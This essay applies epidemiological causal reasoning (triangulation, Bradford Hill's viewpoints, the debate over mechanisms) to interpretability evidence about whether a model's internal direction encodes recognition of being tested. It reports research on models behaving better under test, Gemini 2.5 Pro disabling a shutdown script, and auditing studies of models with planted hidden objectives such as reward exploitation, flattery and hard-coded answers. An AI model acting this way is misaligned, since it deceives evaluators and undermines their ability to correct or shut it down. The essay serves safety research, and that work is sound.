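| Approach | Data | Expected bias | Mean length of exposure | Lower risk per 10 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials of blood-pressure drugs | 25 trials, 109,797 people | Exaggerates: credits systolic pressure with the effect of lowering diastolic pressure too | 4.6 years | About 20% |
| Prospective cohorts | 61 studies, 958,074 people | Exaggerates: incomplete adjustment for body fat and height | 13.2 years | Between the other two |
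| Mendelian randomisation | 22,223 cases, 64,762 controls | Little or none found in further checks | 54.9 years | About 50% |

Lower blood pressure reduces risk in all three approaches, but the size of the effect differs. The expected biases cannot explain the difference, because they would inflate the trial and cohort estimates relative to the genetic one, and those estimates are smaller. Length of exposure is a better explanation, since a drug trial compares a few years of lower pressure with a few years of higher pressure, whereas a genetic variant acts over a lifetime. The effect increases with length of exposure across the three approaches, and Lawlor and colleagues conclude that lower pressure prevents heart disease and prevents more of it the longer it lasts.

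The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Three effect sizes would fall in the same order as three durations by chance one time in six. Also, about twelve times the exposure goes with only about three times the effect, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Later genetic evidence is mixed. In their own analysis, Wang and colleagues found that 10 mmHg higher pressure raised the odds of new coronary disease by 29% to 37%. That implies 22% to 27% lower odds for 10 mmHg lower pressure, which is not far from the trial figure, so there is little difference for length of exposure to explain. Wang and colleagues still favour cumulative harm because genetically higher pressure before 55 predicted disease independently of pressure after 55, although their genetic measures were weak for this purpose. *Blood Pressure and Mortality in Mexico City* supports cumulative harm more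 clearly. It links 10 mmHg higher lifelong pressure to 73% higher cardiovascular mortality, a larger effect than the same study found for pressure measured in middle age.

### Planning triangulation in advance

The blood-pressure example raises the worry that researchers who can appeal to bias, duration and timing after seeing the results can reconcile almost any set of estimates. Lawlor and colleagues' second example, the effect of a mother's blood glucose in pregnancy on birthweight, shows how this can happen. A trial and a genetic study both gave estimates of more than 300 grams per extra mmol/l, while cohort regressions gave about 115 grams. If duration mattered, the trial should have shown the weakest effect, and if late pregnancy was a sensitive period, the genetic study should have, but neither did. Lawlor and colleagues suggested that duration did matter and that the trial estimate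 was exaggerated, but said the question needed more evidence.

Some explanations of this kind are worth pursuing, but researchers then need to test them on new data. For instance, researchers proposed only after the trial results came out that the effect of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease depends on when it is used.

The best protection is to commit to expectations early. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven steps. Researchers state the causal question, draw a diagram of the assumed causes, identify the available data and choose the methods. They then state the specific question each method addresses, work out how each bias would affect the result, and write down what they expect to find.

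One of their examples is a study by Esen and colleagues of whether antidepressants in pregnancy cause ADHD in children. The study adjusted for confounders in the ordinary way and added three comparisons, each designed to address a particular rival explanation. One used fathers who took antidepressants, another used siblings whose mother had taken the drugs in only one pregnancy, and the third used mothers who had stopped before becoming pregnant.

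Treur and colleagues also use "triangulation" more loosely than Lawlor and colleagues. They count different samples, different measurements and several types of statistical method as possible forms of it. A reader who sees the word in an abstract therefore has to check whether the biases differ.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022), Kristina Thayer of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that triangulation was appealing but difficult to turn into a standard procedure. The agency was interested because the usual approach, scoring studies for risk of bias and excluding the poor ones, discards the contrasts that triangulation relies on. Neil Pearce, an epidemiologist, acknowledged that scoring is popular because regulatory committees are under pressure from many sides and need a paper trail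 for their decisions.

A review of low-dose radiation and cancer, which Amy Berrington de González described at the National Academies workshop, shows how much work triangulation can take. Her team could usually judge the direction of a bias but found its size much harder to estimate from published data. Only a few studies seemed likely to exaggerate the risk, and leaving them out did not change the conclusion. Most of the likely errors would have hidden a risk, which strengthened the case that low doses cause cancer. The review took a long time and, she said, "an enormous group of people with all sorts of expertise". An interpretability team with a few weeks before a release would have to do a much smaller review.

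### Two attempts in interpretability

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes three tests for a circuit. In the worked example, a model translates into French and must choose a masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive form. A score M measures how strongly the model prefers the inclusive form.

- **Necessity:** knocking out the circuit must lower M by at least a set amount.
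- **Sufficiency:** patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement must move M in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- **Invariance:** patching in activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language must leave M almost unchanged. So must patching components that only track which language the text is in.

Long samples many interventions of these kinds and calculates T, the proportion that turn out as predicted. The circuit passes only if T reaches a threshold η in every language. To set η, Long would run the same tests on placebo circuits, such as randomly chosen components, and pick a value that few of them reach. This step is essential because a component that does nothing passes every invariance test. Long specifies models, datasets and rival methods for an experiment but reports no results from it, so the rule's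 error rate is unknown.

This is only partly triangulation by Lawlor and colleagues' criteria, because all the tests replace activations. Long treats even ablation as a special case of patching. If replacing activations pushes the model into a state it never normally enters, the necessity and sufficiency tests can both give misleading results.

Changing the language is more like comparing Britain with poorer countries in the breastfeeding research, and it can rule out explanations that depend on the language. It wouldn't help the developer much, because a safety test translated into German has the same stakes as the original, so a direction for stakes would pass as easily as a direction for test recognition. The claim and the rival explanation the team is worried about have to predict different results across the variants, and Long accepts that the method depends heavily on how well researchers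 choose them.

The other attempt is a grading scheme called the mechanistic validity framework. *Verdict Tier 4* describes the second-highest of its five grades, "Triangulated", which requires several methods with non-overlapping assumptions to converge on one mechanism. Researchers must name at least two methods and state what each assumes. They must also show that the finding extends to other models or inputs, make at least three testable predictions, and confirm at least two of them with different methods. Running activation patching twice with different settings counts as replication rather than triangulation. If the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption, the claim drops a grade.

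The scheme measures convergence using a "robust core", the set of components that every method finds. If two methods find sets A and B, the core is A ∩ B, and their overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. In the framework's example of induction heads in GPT-2 small, a manual search and an automated one had an overlap of 0.72. Claims about the core have more support than claims about components that only one method found.

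A robust core protects against errors specific to one method, but an error the methods share will put the same wrong component in both sets. The framework's second example, a robust core for indirect object identification (the Mary-and-John task), carries this risk. A manual analysis and two automated methods agree on the core, but all three rank components by how the output changes when activations are replaced, or by an estimate of that change. Under the framework's own rule, their agreement looks closer to replication than to triangulation.

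Induction heads are a better example, at least in small models, where the evidence includes an analysis of the weights. A badly chosen replacement activation cannot distort that analysis. Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models is weaker and would get a lower grade.

### Applying the criteria to the four kinds of evidence

The table below applies Lawlor and colleagues' criteria to interpretability. The application is this report's own, not a published result. It assumes a role claim, such as "this direction carries recognition of tests and so improves conduct". "Exaggerates" means the bias makes the claim look better supported than it is.

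| Kind of evidence | Main bias | Likely direction | Shares a bias with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Another property of the prompts goes along with the concept | Exaggerates | Co-perturbation, if the changed prompts also change that property; ablation, if the direction was fitted to the same prompts |
| Co-perturbation | The disturbance changes several things at once | Usually exaggerates | Co-occurrence, as above; ablation, if both also disturb the same unrelated function |
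| Ablation, patching, steering | The intervention affects other content or damages the model generally | Exaggerates | Each other, if they act on the same direction; co-occurrence and co-perturbation, as above |
| | Backup components take over | Understates | None of the other kinds, as a rule |
| Mechanistic plausibility | Researchers devise the account after seeing the results | Exaggerates | Any line of evidence that the account was devised to explain |

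Most of these biases favour the claim, so collecting all four kinds of evidence is not enough for triangulation. The developer's team has all four, but a single mistake about stakes could still explain them.

The team's results also do not meet the second criterion, because its probe and its ablation measure different things. To make them comparable, the team could use each method to estimate how much misconduct would rise if the direction were inactive, adjusting the observational estimate for stakes.

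The nearest equivalent to length of exposure is how much of the signal each method removes. Rewriting the tests might halve the activity along the direction, whereas ablation removes all of it in the ablated layers. The two methods should then give different estimates even if the claim is true, so the team should say beforehand how large a difference it expects.

A negative control would probably help most. The team could ablate the direction on high-stakes requests from real users, where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the direction represents only test recognition, ablation should change little. Suppose instead that serious errors rise by 3 percentage points. In the safety tests, ablation raised misconduct by 8 points, from 2% to 10%. If the side effects are similar in size in both settings, about 5 points remain that could reflect test recognition. Backup components may have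 hidden part of the true effect, so 5 points would be a cautious estimate. Unlike in the team's original results, the main remaining bias in this estimate would work against the team's claim.

Mechanistic plausibility fits the criteria least well. A plausible account doesn't estimate an effect, so it can't be compared with the other estimates. An account devised to explain the results will also agree with them whether or not it is true. Health agencies still give weight to mechanisms. At the National Academies workshop, Kyle Steenland pointed out that mechanistic studies had supported the classification of ethylene oxide as a known human carcinogen.

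## The case for weighing many considerations, including mechanism

Mechanisms don't fit naturally into triangulation, but an older approach in epidemiology includes them. Researchers list everything that bears on a causal claim and use their judgement to weigh it all together. The best-known list comes from *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture by the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

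### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill asked what researchers should consider before concluding that one thing causes another, when they have found a clear association that chance cannot explain. His main example was smoking and lung cancer. Nobody could run the decisive experiment, which would have meant randomly assigning teenagers to smoke for decades, so the case had to rest on many kinds of imperfect evidence.

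The table lists Hill's nine viewpoints with the evidence on smoking. Retrospective studies start from patients and ask about their past, while prospective studies follow people forward in time. The last column is only a loose analogy.

| Viewpoint | In the smoking debate | Nearest counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers | Co-occurrence: how well the signal predicts the behaviour |
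| Consistency | 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies found the association | Any kind of evidence, repeated with other models, prompts and methods |
| Specificity | Smoking raised lung cancer deaths by 900% or more, and other causes of death by far less | Ablation with a control: this behaviour suffers and others do not |
| Temporality | Prospective studies recorded smoking before the deaths | Co-occurrence during training: the component forms no later than the behaviour |
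| Biological gradient | The death rate rose steadily with cigarettes per day | Co-perturbation, or steering at several strengths |
| Plausibility | Researchers already knew that tar causes skin cancer | Mechanistic plausibility |
| Coherence | Smoking and lung cancer had risen together over a generation | Mechanistic plausibility: no conflict with the architecture or training |
| Experiment | Do people who stop smoking get less lung cancer? | Ablation, patching and steering |
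| Analogy | Hill's example was thalidomide, which made harm from other drugs in pregnancy easier to believe | Mechanistic plausibility: similar components in smaller models |

Some of these matches need qualifying. Hill mostly used "experiment" to mean removing a suspected cause, such as by reducing dust in a factory, and seeing whether the disease declines. This resembles ablation if only the dust changes, but is closer to co-perturbation if the factory also replaces its machines. Temporality is less informative inside a model than in medicine, because within a single run earlier layers always act before later ones.

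Hill's first consideration was the strength of the association. Among British doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers each year, compared with 0.57, 1.39 and 2.27 per 1,000 light, moderate and heavy smokers, which is 8, 20 and 32 times as many. Hill argued that if a hidden factor caused both the smoking and the cancer, it would have to follow smoking so closely that researchers should be able to detect it.

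The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues had already expressed this idea in algebra in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the death rate among smokers will be higher by a ratio of

(1 + (r − 1)p₁) / (1 + (r − 1)p₀).

This ratio can't exceed either r or p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold difference, the factor would therefore have to raise the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

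The same argument doesn't help the developer whose team has found a direction for "I am being tested", because high stakes correlate closely with being tested. If 90% of the test prompts and 5% of the ordinary ones have high stakes, then p₁/p₀ is 18, and stakes alone could produce a very strong association between the direction and the tests.

Hill warned against turning his viewpoints into "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". He said that none of them could settle whether a relationship was causal, and none was indispensable. He wanted them to help researchers decide whether there was "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". The evidence from the developer's team plainly has another explanation, however many of the nine viewpoints it satisfies.

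### Objections to causal criteria

Many epidemiologists came to use the viewpoints as criteria anyway, and the criteria attracted harsh criticism. Davey Smith, in *Post-“Modern Epidemiology”*, quotes a 1993 book on causal inference that called them "an intellectual disgrace". Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, are more measured but find a serious problem with almost every criterion.

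- **Strength:** Birth order is strongly associated with Down syndrome, but only because later children tend to have older mothers. A strong association rules out a single weak confounder or a modest bias, and nothing more.
- **Consistency:** A cause may act only when other causes are present. Blood transfusions transmit HIV only if the blood contains the virus, so studies can disagree about a real effect.
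- **Specificity:** Smoking causes many diseases. Specificity helps only when the causal claim itself predicts an effect on one outcome and no effect on another.
- **Temporality:** A cause must come before its effect. However, finding the reverse order in some cases doesn't show that the cause never operates in others.
- **Biological gradient:** Some causes have thresholds, and a confounder can produce a smooth gradient. The risk of Down syndrome rises steadily with birth order.
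- **Plausibility:** This often reflects what people already believe. A writer in 1861 ridiculed the idea that vermin spread typhus, but body lice do spread it.
- **Coherence:** If a claim conflicts with accepted facts, the accepted facts may be wrong.
- **Experiment:** Every experimental result has alternative explanations.
- **Analogy:** An imaginative scientist can find an analogy for anything.

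Their example for experiments is especially relevant to ablation. Suppose someone believes that swamp gas causes malaria and tests this by draining some swamps and leaving others. Malaria declines where the swamps were drained, as the theory predicted, but it does so because mosquitoes breed in swamps. The intervention works even though the proposed mechanism is wrong. The developer's ablation result is open to the same doubt, since stakes could also explain it.

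Rothman and Greenland show that only temporality is necessary for causation and that none of Hill's viewpoints is sufficient, and Hill had said much the same. Their more important complaint is that someone with a favourite theory can go through the list collecting support for that theory without ever comparing it with a rival. They would prefer researchers to derive predictions on which rival theories disagree, and to measure the size of an effect along with the likely errors in that measurement.

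Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, point out that Hill never called his viewpoints criteria. Later teachers turned them into a checklist without any method for deciding when a claim satisfies an item or how to combine the results. They also knew of no study that had checked whether conclusions reached with such criteria hold up better than others. They criticize Hill too, for sometimes relying on intuition to judge that an association was too strong for bias to explain. Later research found that even experts have poor quantitative intuition.

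At the end of his lecture, Hill said that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence and replace a probably carcinogenic factory oil on fair evidence, but he would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the foods they like. Phillips and Goodman regret the loss of this lesson most, though they call the first example poorly chosen because losing a useful drug does harm patients. They add that keeping things as they are is also a decision. If the developer releases the model because the evidence about the direction is incomplete, it is still acting on a judgement about that evidence.

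### What pluralists and formalists disagree about

In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, published in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) argued more heatedly against what they saw as a growing orthodoxy. According to them, its followers accept a causal claim as well defined only if it refers to an intervention people could actually carry out, and value observational studies only as far as these resemble randomised trials.

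Vandenbroucke and colleagues' main practical objection is that the value of evidence depends on which rival explanations remain. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited constitution might make people both likely to smoke and likely to get lung cancer. Time trends are usually very weak evidence for a cause, but here they were decisive, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and genes cannot spread through a population that fast. A fixed ranking of evidence would have put these trends far below a study of identical twins of whom only one smoked, but researchers did not publish the results of such a study until 1996, long after the argument was over.

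Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG*, recommend "inference to the best explanation", in which researchers compare candidate explanations and accept the one that would best account for all the evidence. Their example comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why many more women died of childbed fever in one maternity division of his hospital than in the division next door. Overcrowding and bad air affected both, so they couldn't explain the difference. He had the priest who visited the dying stay out of sight, and then had all the women deliver on their sides, but the difference remained.

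Then a colleague cut his finger during an autopsy and died of a similar illness. Medical students examined women in the first division, often straight after autopsies, while midwives, who did no autopsies, staffed the second. Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, and the death rate fell to that of the second division. His failed attempts strengthened this result by showing that changing the ward's routine did not by itself reduce deaths. His explanation also accounted for the lower death rate among women who gave birth outside the hospital, whom the students had not examined.

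Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016) reply in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that the critics misunderstood the approach. It requires an intervention to be clear enough to think about, even if nobody could carry it out. They argue that an ideal study would be randomised, large and long, and would exclude no one, and that a real observational study often comes closer to this ideal than a real trial does. They also say that researchers who use the formal approach already use time trends and negative controls. In their view, the critics chose famous successes of informal reasoning and left out its many failures.

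Because both sides want to combine studies and rule out alternative explanations, much of their argument is about who caricatured whom. They still disagree about how to treat evidence when nobody has spelled out how it bears on the question. Vandenbroucke and colleagues think that weighing such evidence takes judgement that no current formal method captures. Daniel and colleagues reply that anyone who uses the evidence is assuming some connection, and that leaving it unstated makes mistakes more likely.

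The two sides also tend to have different claims in mind. Daniel and colleagues distinguish the claim that an exposure causes a disease from the claim that it raises the risk by, say, 20%. Pluralists have their most impressive successes with the first kind of claim, but the developer needs both. A pluralist could determine whether the direction carries the model's recognition of tests by ruling out rival explanations. But weighing viewpoints can't establish whether to expect 10% misconduct in deployment, because that requires estimating the size of an effect.

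Some formal researchers also object that the statement "obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year" is too vague, because diet, exercise and surgery might each prevent a different number. Vandenbroucke and colleagues reply that "exercise" is vague too, since running and boxing may have different effects, and that one could ask for more detail forever. Sometimes the details hardly matter, as with blood pressure drugs that work in different ways but have broadly similar benefits.

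The question "What would the model do if it did not recognise the test?" is vague in the same way, because the team could prevent recognition by rewriting the prompt, ablating the direction or retraining the model. If all three gave a misconduct rate of about 10%, the team could ignore the differences between them, as doctors often can with different ways of changing blood pressure. But if the rates were 4%, 10% and 25%, the question would have no single answer, and the team would have to say which intervention best represents deployment.

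*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* tries to bring the two approaches together by reading each viewpoint as a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It finds that some viewpoints depend on many such claims about a wider system of causes, and can offer little guidance. This is a reasonable criticism of coherence and analogy in particular, but it is less damaging to Hill's underlying question about other explanations, which both sides in 2016 accepted.

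### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Hill thought a plausible mechanism was helpful but researchers could not demand one. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson went further, arguing that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects the two. The difference-making evidence has to show a correlation that persists after researchers allow for plausible confounders. The mechanism has to be able to account for that correlation, though researchers don't need to know its details.

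The best argument for the thesis is that researchers can adjust only for confounders they have thought of. A correlation may remain after every adjustment and still come from a common cause that nobody suspected. Researchers are less likely to mistake such a correlation for causation if they also have good evidence of a mechanism. For example, some large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest mobile phone users, but there was little evidence of a mechanism, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which has its own rules for mechanistic evidence, did not treat the link as established.

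A mechanism can also help researchers extend a finding to new circumstances. If a drug works in adults through a process that operates the same way in children, that is some reason to expect it to work in children. The developer has the same need because it must use test results to make a decision about deployment. It would learn more about deployment from a well-supported account of what activates the direction than from another hundred ablations on test prompts.

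However, Hill's example of nickel refiners in South Wales suggests that difference-making evidence can sometimes be enough. Over ten years, sixteen men out of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when about one death would be expected from national rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death would be expected. The excess occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes, and not among those who joined after the refinery made certain changes in 1923. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill thought people would still call the work dangerous without hesitation.

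Defenders of the thesis can reply that the pattern showed that some mechanism existed, even if nobody knew what it was. This answers the example but makes the requirement much weaker, because if good enough difference-making evidence can show that a mechanism exists, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds little when the other evidence is already good.

Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous and that only weaker versions of it are true. One ambiguity is whether "mechanistic evidence" means evidence from a particular type of study or evidence about a mechanism. The distinction matters a good deal in interpretability because one experiment can provide evidence about both difference-making and mechanism. Activation patching tests what makes a difference, but a researcher who patches only the connection between two attention heads also learns something about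 the mechanism. It is therefore more sensible to ask for both kinds of evidence than to insist that they come from separate types of study.

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, also took a middle position in 2011. He argued that good controlled studies can establish an effect without reasoning about mechanisms, and that such reasoning is riskier than its supporters assume. Researchers often don't know all the steps between a treatment and its outcome, and the steps they do know can interact in unexpected ways. Several drugs with convincing mechanisms have failed in trials. But Howick would accept reasoning from a mechanism as evidence when researchers know all the steps and have accounted for their complications.

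The developer's explanation would have trouble meeting this standard. It requires that training rewarded good behaviour mostly in settings that looked like tests, that the model learned to recognise such settings, that it represents them along this direction, and that later layers use the direction to determine how carefully the model behaves. If the team were 90% confident in each of these four steps given the previous ones, it should be only about 66% confident in the whole explanation, even if every step sounds convincing.

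### Plausibility when researchers can read the weights

Rothman and Greenland doubt that studying mechanisms in fine detail gives biologists special access to causes. They argue that even a very detailed study of cells yields only associations on a smaller scale, and that laboratory work is stronger only because scientists can control the conditions. This objection has less force for neural networks, because the computer calculates each output using numbers called weights. A researcher who has a model's weights has the full set of equations and doesn't have to infer them from observations.

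In a very simple model this makes plausibility close to proof. Take a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, and ignore a rescaling step. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into activations, W_OV the matrix that determines what a head passes on, and W_U the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token. The product

W_U W_OV W_E

is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Each entry gives the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. If the head copies tokens, the entries that pair a token with itself should be unusually large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a researcher can check this for all 2.5 billion pairs, far more than any set of test prompts could cover.

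Biologists almost never have a mechanism in this form. But as with induction heads, researchers can't tell from the weights how much of the model's overall ability depends on the head, or from the table how often the head attends to a given token in real text. In large models, MLPs transform the activations between layers, so one matrix product no longer describes the path from input to output. Researchers still have every weight, but they need approximations and judgement to say what the weights do together.

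The weights also aren't labeled with human concepts. The developer's team could multiply its direction by the input weights of each later component to find out which components can respond to it, using random directions for comparison. If some components that affect caution respond strongly, this supports the claim that the model uses the direction. It gives no reason to think the direction represents tests rather than stakes, because the same later components would respond to it in either case. To distinguish the two, the team would have to work backwards to find out what activates the direction.

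Researchers with full access to a model's weights can still make up an explanation that fits the weights. Méloux and colleagues could read every weight in their tiny XOR network but could not narrow the explanations down to one. Large models have many more components and can be described in many more ways, so a researcher who already has a result can usually find a mechanism that fits it.

Finding such a mechanism may add little support for a claim. Suppose a team can find a satisfying one for 95% of its true claims and 80% of its false ones. Finding one should then raise the team's confidence in a claim from 50% to only about 54%. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones, but a team could estimate its own by asking colleagues to explain each result in a mixture of real and fabricated ones.

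### Mechanisms predicted beforehand and mechanisms supplied later

Hill noted that doctors can sometimes work out what a working environment might do to people and then look for those effects, but that they more often find an association first and then look for its cause. A mechanism is much stronger evidence when the researcher uses it to predict an effect before looking, because the prediction could have failed. If true claims pass a test 80% of the time and false ones 10% of the time, passing should raise confidence from 50% to about 89%.

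Even a prediction written down early may not favor one theory over a rival, because both may predict the same thing. Krieger and Davey Smith give this as a reason not to treat prediction as special when comparing explanations. The developer's team could have predicted that ablation would increase misconduct, and the result would still have fitted the stakes explanation equally well. A prediction is most useful when the main rival predicts something else.

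Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute of this kind about oestrogen therapy, which studies had linked to cancer of the womb lining. Some researchers suggested that oestrogen only caused bleeding, which sent women to their doctors, who then found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. If this was right, the association should have been strongest among women who had recently started treatment, since the bleeding tends to begin early. If oestrogen caused the cancers, the risk should have increased with longer use.

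Among recent users, the association was the same for long-term and short-term treatment. Rothman and Greenland conclude that early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. That seems right, but the result isn't quite what the causal theory predicted either, because the risk did not increase with duration. The result is much stronger evidence against the early-detection explanation than for the causal one.

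A mechanism supplied later can still be valuable, because it can explain facts that nobody used in constructing it. In the early twentieth century, children in orphanages in the American South often developed pellagra, a serious disease that many doctors attributed to germs or contaminated corn. Neither theory explained why the staff stayed well. Joseph Goldberger proposed that the children were ill because their diet of corn mush lacked something, while the staff ate other food as well. As Krieger and Davey Smith point out, this also explained why pellagra was seasonal among poor farming families, who could afford a varied diet for only part of the year. Goldberger later tested the idea with experiments on people and animals, and subsequent research identified the missing nutrient as niacin.

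A result is a good test of a proposed mechanism only if the researchers could not have adjusted the mechanism to fit it. An old dataset that the developer's team has never examined can be nearly as good a test as a new experiment, but a new experiment is a poor test if the team changes its explanation after seeing the outcome and still counts the result as a success. The team should therefore record its explanation, the result it expects, and the result it would expect under the stakes explanation before looking at the data.

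Interpretability researchers can also test a claim about how a mechanism developed, which doctors can seldom do. To check its training-based explanation, the developer's team could train a smaller copy of the model, rewarding good behaviour equally whether or not the setting resembles a test and keeping the same mix of high and low stakes. Ablating the corresponding direction should affect behaviour much less than before if the team is right, and about as much as before if the direction represents stakes.

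## The case for judging by prediction on cases with known answers

If predictions made in advance are such good evidence, researchers might not need to weigh different kinds of evidence. They could ask only whether a finding predicts or controls what a model does in new cases with known answers. On this view, a claim that rests on one probe but has passed such a test deserves more trust than a claim that has all four kinds of evidence but has not been tested this way.

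### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted roughly this position in late 2025. Its post *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, summarised the alternative as work that researchers can validate on today's models. They validate it with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. If the goal is to understand something, the task can be to derive a falsifiable prediction from an explanation and check it.

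The team's best argument is its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what the improvement meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that, if the features were good units of analysis, a classifier built from a few of them should perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The classifier mostly didn't, and the team cut back its work on the method, though it still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

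In another of its cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, one to finish its maths problems and one to accept shutdown. When the team added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The main rival explanation, a drive for self-preservation, would presumably have left some resistance, so the result favours confusion. The team did not need access to the model's internals for this test.

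The team's most prominent example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, fits the team's own standard less well. Steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests from zero to about 8%, so it controlled behaviour, but there was no known deployment rate to check the 8% against. The hypothetical developer's 10% can't be checked either, for the same reason.

### Finding objectives that someone has planted

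In an auditing game, the answer is known because one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective, which involved exploiting flaws in the model's reward. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

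One model and four teams are too few to rate a method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

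With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that use the target's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on one of the four types of target. They made the agent slightly worse on the two types whose training had also penalised confessions. The hardest type had an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools.

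We can learn little about the evidence itself from some of these failures. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A safety decision also requires knowing how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The success rates don't measure this because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour.

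The rates also depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, but the success of four interpretability tools still varied greatly between versions. Quirks mixed into the model's original training, as might happen by accident, were often harder to find than those added afterwards.

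That suggests that planted models make the tools look better than they are, but some evidence suggests they can also make a tool look worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalysed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words they favour, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). It may therefore work poorly on a model that crude training has damaged. The 19 models are variants of only three quirks, though, so they aren't independent cases. For now, a success rate from an auditing game reflects both the tool and the training recipe, and nobody knows which recipe most resembles the way a dangerous objective would arise.

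### Fixing the prediction first

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds advance prediction into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict:** derive a falsifiable prediction from the mechanism, register the exact test before generating the test data, and apply it blind to new models.
2. **Intervene:** alter the mechanism, with controls and at several strengths.
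3. **Validate:** check that the claim itself holds under new conditions, without retuning any settings.

Bugaud tried this approach on simple recurrent networks, with a claim about dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. Blind predictions on 300 newly trained networks had an AUROC of 0.97. Editing the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. The most reassuring result is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, so the test was hard to pass.

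The framework is for claims about populations of networks. A developer with one large model can't train 300 more, so it would have to use new prompts or a few smaller copies instead, which would weaken the statistical evidence.

Eftekharizadeh asks more specifically what result would show that the *named* variable is not responsible, and gives each common inference its own control. In the setting where an expert's sentence favours a wrong answer, the claim was that the model draws on that cue when it later explains itself.

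| Positive result | Innocent explanation | Control that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any text | Equally important components of the same kind, in the same layer, recover as much |
| Activations moved from the answer into the explanation change it | Any foreign activation would | Activations from a run with a different cue, or a neutral prompt of equal length, change it as much |
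| A direction predicts which option the cue named | The information is there but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has an equal effect |

Researchers then count only the excess over the control. If Δ is the measured effect, I_C the intervention on the variable and I₀ the matched control, the evidence for the claim is

Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀).

Eftekharizadeh also fixed the methods and thresholds in advance, chose the layer without looking at the intervention's results, and analysed the final test data once. In the three main models, no result passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the model's answer. A failed control means only "not established", since the model might use the cue by a route nobody tested.

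The scrambled-label control would not help the developer's team. Scrambling the labels "test" and "ordinary" also removes any information about stakes, so a direction for stakes would easily beat the control. The team would need a control that keeps the stakes and removes only the test, and to design one it would first have to consider stakes as a possible explanation.

### How well probes transfer

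Probes for lying and deception are the best-studied example of findings that predict well on familiar data. Several evaluations have tested them on other kinds of data.

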